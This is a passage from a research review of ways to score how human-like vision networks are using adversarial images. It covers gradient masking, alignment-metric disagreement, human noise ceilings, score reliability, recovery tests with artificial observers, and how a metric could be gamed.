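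The survey also doesn't rule out that making a network more brain-like makes it more robust. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) cites work in which training networks to match activity in monkey IT improved both their robustness and their agreement with people. It also cites evidence that adversarially trained networks may not use human-like features. Existing networks differ in architecture and training data as well as alignment, which could hide an effect that a controlled experiment would find.

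### Networks that hide their gradients

Hoak and colleagues had to leave out all seven networks in the VOneNet family because AutoAttack could not run on them properly. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) introduced these networks, which place a model of the primary visual cortex in front of an ordinary network. The paper reported that they were much more robust, and that random variation in the model neurons played a large part.

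The difficulty is gradient masking, which occurs when a network's gradient is of little use to an attacker even though small changes to the image could still fool the network. Suppose a network begins by rounding every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 8. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A change of a few levels could still push many pixels over a rounding boundary and alter the answer. Random variation in a network is a different problem because it changes the gradient on each run, though an attacker can reduce this effect by averaging over many runs.

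Hoak and colleagues suspect that earlier work overestimated the robustness of VOneNets. They may be right, but being unable to run an attack on these networks doesn't show that a better attack would succeed. Excluding VOneNets also removed some of the models that most deliberately imitate the brain.

Gradient masking would also affect a test of human susceptibility. An experimenter who attacked the rounding network would show people almost unaltered photographs, find no bias, and wrongly conclude that the network and people respond to different things. Before testing people, the experimenter should check that the perturbations work on the attacked network and on retrained copies of it. AutoAttack can help because one of its four attacks uses no gradients.

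### Attack size and the regions people use

The survey by Linsley and colleagues comes closer to human perception because it examines where perturbations fall in an image. For 283 networks and 1,000 photographs, each from a different ImageNet category, they searched for the smallest perturbation, by L2 norm, that changed each network's answer. They then correlated each perturbation with a ClickMe map of the regions people use to recognise the object.

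More accurate networks needed larger perturbations (a correlation of 0.70 with ImageNet accuracy), but those perturbations overlapped less with the regions people use (−0.53). One of the most accurate networks, at 89.6%, had an average overlap of −0.15, so its perturbations tended to fall on regions people consider unimportant. MixNet-L was 79.0% accurate but had an overlap of 0.38.

Image size could explain some of the increase in attack length, because images were prepared differently for each network and L2 length grows with the number of pixels. It can't easily explain all of it, since the correlation was still 0.72 when the researchers used L∞ attacks. The attack also took only three steps, so it may have missed shorter perturbations. In the 2025 revision, *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, Feng, Linsley and colleagues used a standard measure of the smallest successful perturbation and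 found the same trade-off.

Networks trained with the neural harmonizer, which encourages a network to use the same image regions as people, largely avoided it. Successful attacks on these networks overlapped with the human maps more than attacks on any other network did. Fooling a harmonized ResNet-50 took perturbations about 61% as long as those needed for an adversarially trained one, and the harmonized network was 14% more accurate on ImageNet. According to Feng and colleagues, adversarial training and harmonization both increase the length of the perturbations needed and their overlap with the human maps, but only harmonized networks keep their accuracy on ordinary photographs.

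Linsley and colleagues expect attacks on harmonized networks to affect people similarly, because the attacks distort features that people rely on, such as a monkey's face. Testing this would only require showing people the images. The overlap scores can't show whether they are right, because convolutional networks scored higher but people preferred the self-attention images.

### Established measures disagree

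Existing measures of alignment rank networks very differently, even without adversarial images. In *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) examined 80 networks with scores on all 69 measures they considered and found an average correlation of only 0.198 between pairs of measures.

Networks' agreement with people's odd-one-out choices correlated more strongly with similarity to the primary visual cortex than with other behavioural measures. Overlap with ClickMe maps did not correlate significantly with any other measure. However, only 42 networks had all the necessary scores, and the researchers corrected strictly for the number of tests, so a correlation had to reach about 0.49 to count as significant, and the analysis could have missed weaker ones.

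Ahlert and colleagues conclude that alignment has several dimensions, assuming that all the measures are sound. Unreliable measurement could also make the correlations look too low. If R is a measure's reliability, meaning the share of its variation that reflects real differences between networks, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

for two measures A and B. If both had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. Noise could therefore account for a good deal of the disagreement, but two measures of the same thing would still correlate at 0.5.

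Averaging the measures doesn't solve the problem. Brain-Score's overall score was the plain average of a neural and a behavioural score. Behavioural scores varied more between networks, so they explained 95% of the variance in the overall score, compared with 33% for neural scores. The two networks with the best overall scores ranked 71st and 75th on the neural score. When Ahlert and colleagues instead averaged each network's ranks on the individual measures, the new ranking correlated at 0.47 with the original.

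A researcher who compared human susceptibility with enough of these measures would probably find some that agreed with it, but that would prove little. The comparison would be more convincing if the researcher chose the measure beforehand and explained why it should relate to people's responses to small image changes.

### A human baseline and a common scale

A raw score of agreement between a network and people is hard to interpret without knowing how much people agree with one another. An error consistency of 0.3 is 75% of the human level if two people typically reach 0.4, but only 50% if they reach 0.6. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, divided each network's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another under the same conditions.

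They also put different kinds of image distortion on one scale of difficulty. A blur setting of 5 and a noise setting of 0.1 have no common unit, so the researchers measured how far each distortion reduced human accuracy:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_{\text{distorted}}-\bar l_{\text{clean}}}{s_{\text{clean}}},\qquad l=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Here a is one participant's accuracy, l̄ is the average of the participants' transformed accuracies, and s is the standard deviation of those values on undistorted images. On undistorted images, l̄ was 2.14 and s was 0.28. If a blur reduces accuracy to 70%, l falls to 0.85 and Δ is about −4.6. A set of noisy images with the same Δ counts as equally difficult, even if it looks very different.

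The ranking of the 31 networks depended on how difficult the images were. Convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers on mildly difficult images, but the reverse was true on harder ones. Networks trained on both images and text ranked highly in both cases. No network agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. Xu and colleagues left out distortions so severe that people were guessing, since agreement on such images means little. Their human baseline is somewhat uncertain because only four people saw each condition, which gives just six pairs to compare.

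*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) applies a similar idea to neural data. It compares a model's pattern of alignment across brain regions with the pattern found between two brains.

Human susceptibility has no equally simple baseline, because researchers can't compute a perturbation on one person and test it on another. They can, however, compare the responses of two groups of participants to estimate a noise ceiling for predicting which images sway people most. This ceiling makes image-by-image predictions easier to interpret than the average bias.

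Perturbation budgets also need to be measured by visibility to people, since two networks' perturbations can be the same size but differ in how easy they are to see. Experimenters could measure how often people can tell an altered photograph from the original, then adjust the budgets until both networks' changes are equally detectable. This would prevent a network from ranking higher just because its changes are easier to see. But it could also hide a real difference in alignment, since a network that responds to the same patterns as people should produce changes that people notice. Reporting results for both equal budgets and equal visibility would show how much the ranking depends on which one is matched.

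### Repeatability and stability

A susceptibility score should come out roughly the same when researchers repeat the test with new participants, new photographs and a retrained copy of the network. Nobody has published a repeated score for individual networks. The Google experiments found a bias in the same direction in all the main conditions, but the ranking of networks could still change from one test to the next.

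Suppose that networks' true choice rates have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and that each measured rate has a standard error of 0.4 points, about the precision of the separate architecture scores. The reliability would be

$$R=\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+0.4^2}\approx 0.61$$

so even a perfect measure of alignment could correlate with the susceptibility score at no more than about 0.78. Differences between photographs and between copies of a network would lower this further.

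The ranking should also hold under reasonable changes to the attack. Linsley and colleagues repeated their analysis with a different norm and found almost the same correlation with accuracy. Researchers studying human susceptibility have varied the budget and the task, and changing the task greatly widened the gap between the two architectures. No study has attacked the same set of networks with several algorithms and compared people's responses to the resulting images.

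Results from robust networks suggest that the choice of test could strongly affect which network looks best, even if each test is accurate. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from L2-trained networks steered people better than those from L∞-trained ones. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports that L2 training also looks very effective when judged only by the images that most excite a network's units. But in the same study, L∞ training gave more interpretable results overall when the test was how far images could vary without changing a unit's response.

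Computer scientists face the same problem when they compare networks with one another. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Chun and colleagues, 2022) measures how similar two networks are by how well attacks transfer between them. This is close to the Google proposal, but with a second network in place of the person. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that the field still needs consistent and fair ways to compare transfer.

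### Recovering a known answer

Nobody knows which network is closest to human vision, so an experiment on people can't show whether a score picked the right one. Researchers can test the score by substituting a network for the people and checking whether the score identifies that network.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran this test on a popular way of comparing networks with people's odd-one-out choices. They fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human choices and added enough randomness to make each network's answers as variable as people's. They then used one network at a time to generate artificial choices and measured how well each of the 20 predicted them after fitting a new transformation. The network that generated the choices should have predicted them best, but even with millions of choices, it did so less than 80% of the time.

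The errors were systematic, with some networks winning too often and others too rarely. Avitan and Golan trace them mainly to the fitted transformation, which changes how a network arranges the images and can make different networks look alike. More flexible fitting improved the predictions but made it harder to tell the networks apart.

This is an argument for human susceptibility, because the score involves no fitting to human data. But the measure still needs to pass its own test. Researchers could use a sister network of one candidate as the artificial participant, add randomness until its choices were about as close to 50% as people's, and then check whether perturbations from the original candidate swayed it more than those from the other candidates.

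If the right candidate's perturbations produced a choice rate of 53% and those of nine others produced 52%, the right candidate would come first only about 67% of the time with 10,000 trials for each candidate, and about 98% of the time with 40,000. The simulation would show whether the real gaps are this small, and it would require only computer time.

Researchers should check whether a measure identifies the correct model when it is among the candidates, and whether the model's closest relatives rank first when it is removed. The second check matters because no candidate is a copy of a human. Avitan and Golan describe earlier work in which a similarity measure identified the correct network when it was among the candidates, but could not reliably distinguish convolutional networks from transformers when that network was missing. Reznik and colleagues used artificial observers to check their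 controversial images, but no one appears to have published such a test for human susceptibility to adversarial images.

### Predicting other human judgments

If human susceptibility measures something general about a network's vision, it should predict how well the network matches people on images unrelated to the attack. Suitable tests include naming silhouettes, choosing the odd one out, and classifying images built to make other networks disagree. Following Xu and colleagues, researchers should include both easy and difficult images, since networks may rank differently on the two.

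Robust accuracy has already failed one test of this kind. It had no detectable link to human agreement among the 17 additional robust networks that Reznik and colleagues examined. The nearest attempt at such a test for human susceptibility is the Google team's comparison with shape bias. The ensemble whose images people preferred also had the higher shape bias, but with only two ensembles, the rankings had a 50% chance of matching even if the measures were unrelated.

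A survey needs about 29 networks to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between susceptibility and another measure, and about 85 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. These numbers assume that the networks are independent. Ten versions of ResNet would provide much less information than ten networks with different architectures and training images. Varying the training images may be especially useful, because *Only Brains Align with Brains* cites a finding that training images influenced alignment with the brain more consistently than architecture did.

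### Training a network to raise the score

Once a measure becomes a target, developers may improve it without improving what it was meant to measure. This could happen with the harmonized networks, because their training pushes their gradients towards ClickMe maps, and Linsley and colleagues then compare attacks that follow those gradients with other ClickMe maps. A high score is good evidence that the training worked, but weaker evidence that the networks see as people do.

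*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) provides a partial check. Harmonization raised one vision transformer's agreement with ClickMe maps from 28.7% to 72.6% of the level of agreement between people. Harmonized networks also improved on Clicktionary, a separate dataset of human importance maps. The improvement therefore isn't limited to one dataset, though both datasets measure only which image regions matter to people.

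Human susceptibility is harder to train for directly, because no one can run backpropagation through a participant. But a developer could collect people's choices, train a model to predict them, and then train a classifier to score well on that model. It's also possible to change a network's gradient while leaving its answers almost untouched. Suppose a person's weights on two pixels are (3, 4) and a network's are (3, −4). The developer adds a term that rises steeply with the second pixel but drops back to zero whenever it reaches 0.001:

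$$f(x)=3x_1-4x_2+(8x_2 \bmod 0.001)$$

The added term never changes the score by more than 0.001. But its slope is 8 almost everywhere, so the network's gradient becomes (3, 4), the same as the person's. An attacker who follows this gradient moves the image by (0.6, 0.8), which sways the person as much as any perturbation of that length can. The network would look perfectly aligned with the person, even though it still responds to the second pixel in the opposite way.

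Testing the attack on the network itself reveals the trick. The gradient predicts that this step will raise the network's score by 5, but the score falls by about 1.4. An attack that uses only the network's outputs would also avoid the false gradient, provided its steps were large enough. Subtler manipulation could be harder to detect. No published study has trained networks to raise their human susceptibility score and then tested whether their agreement with people improved on anything else.
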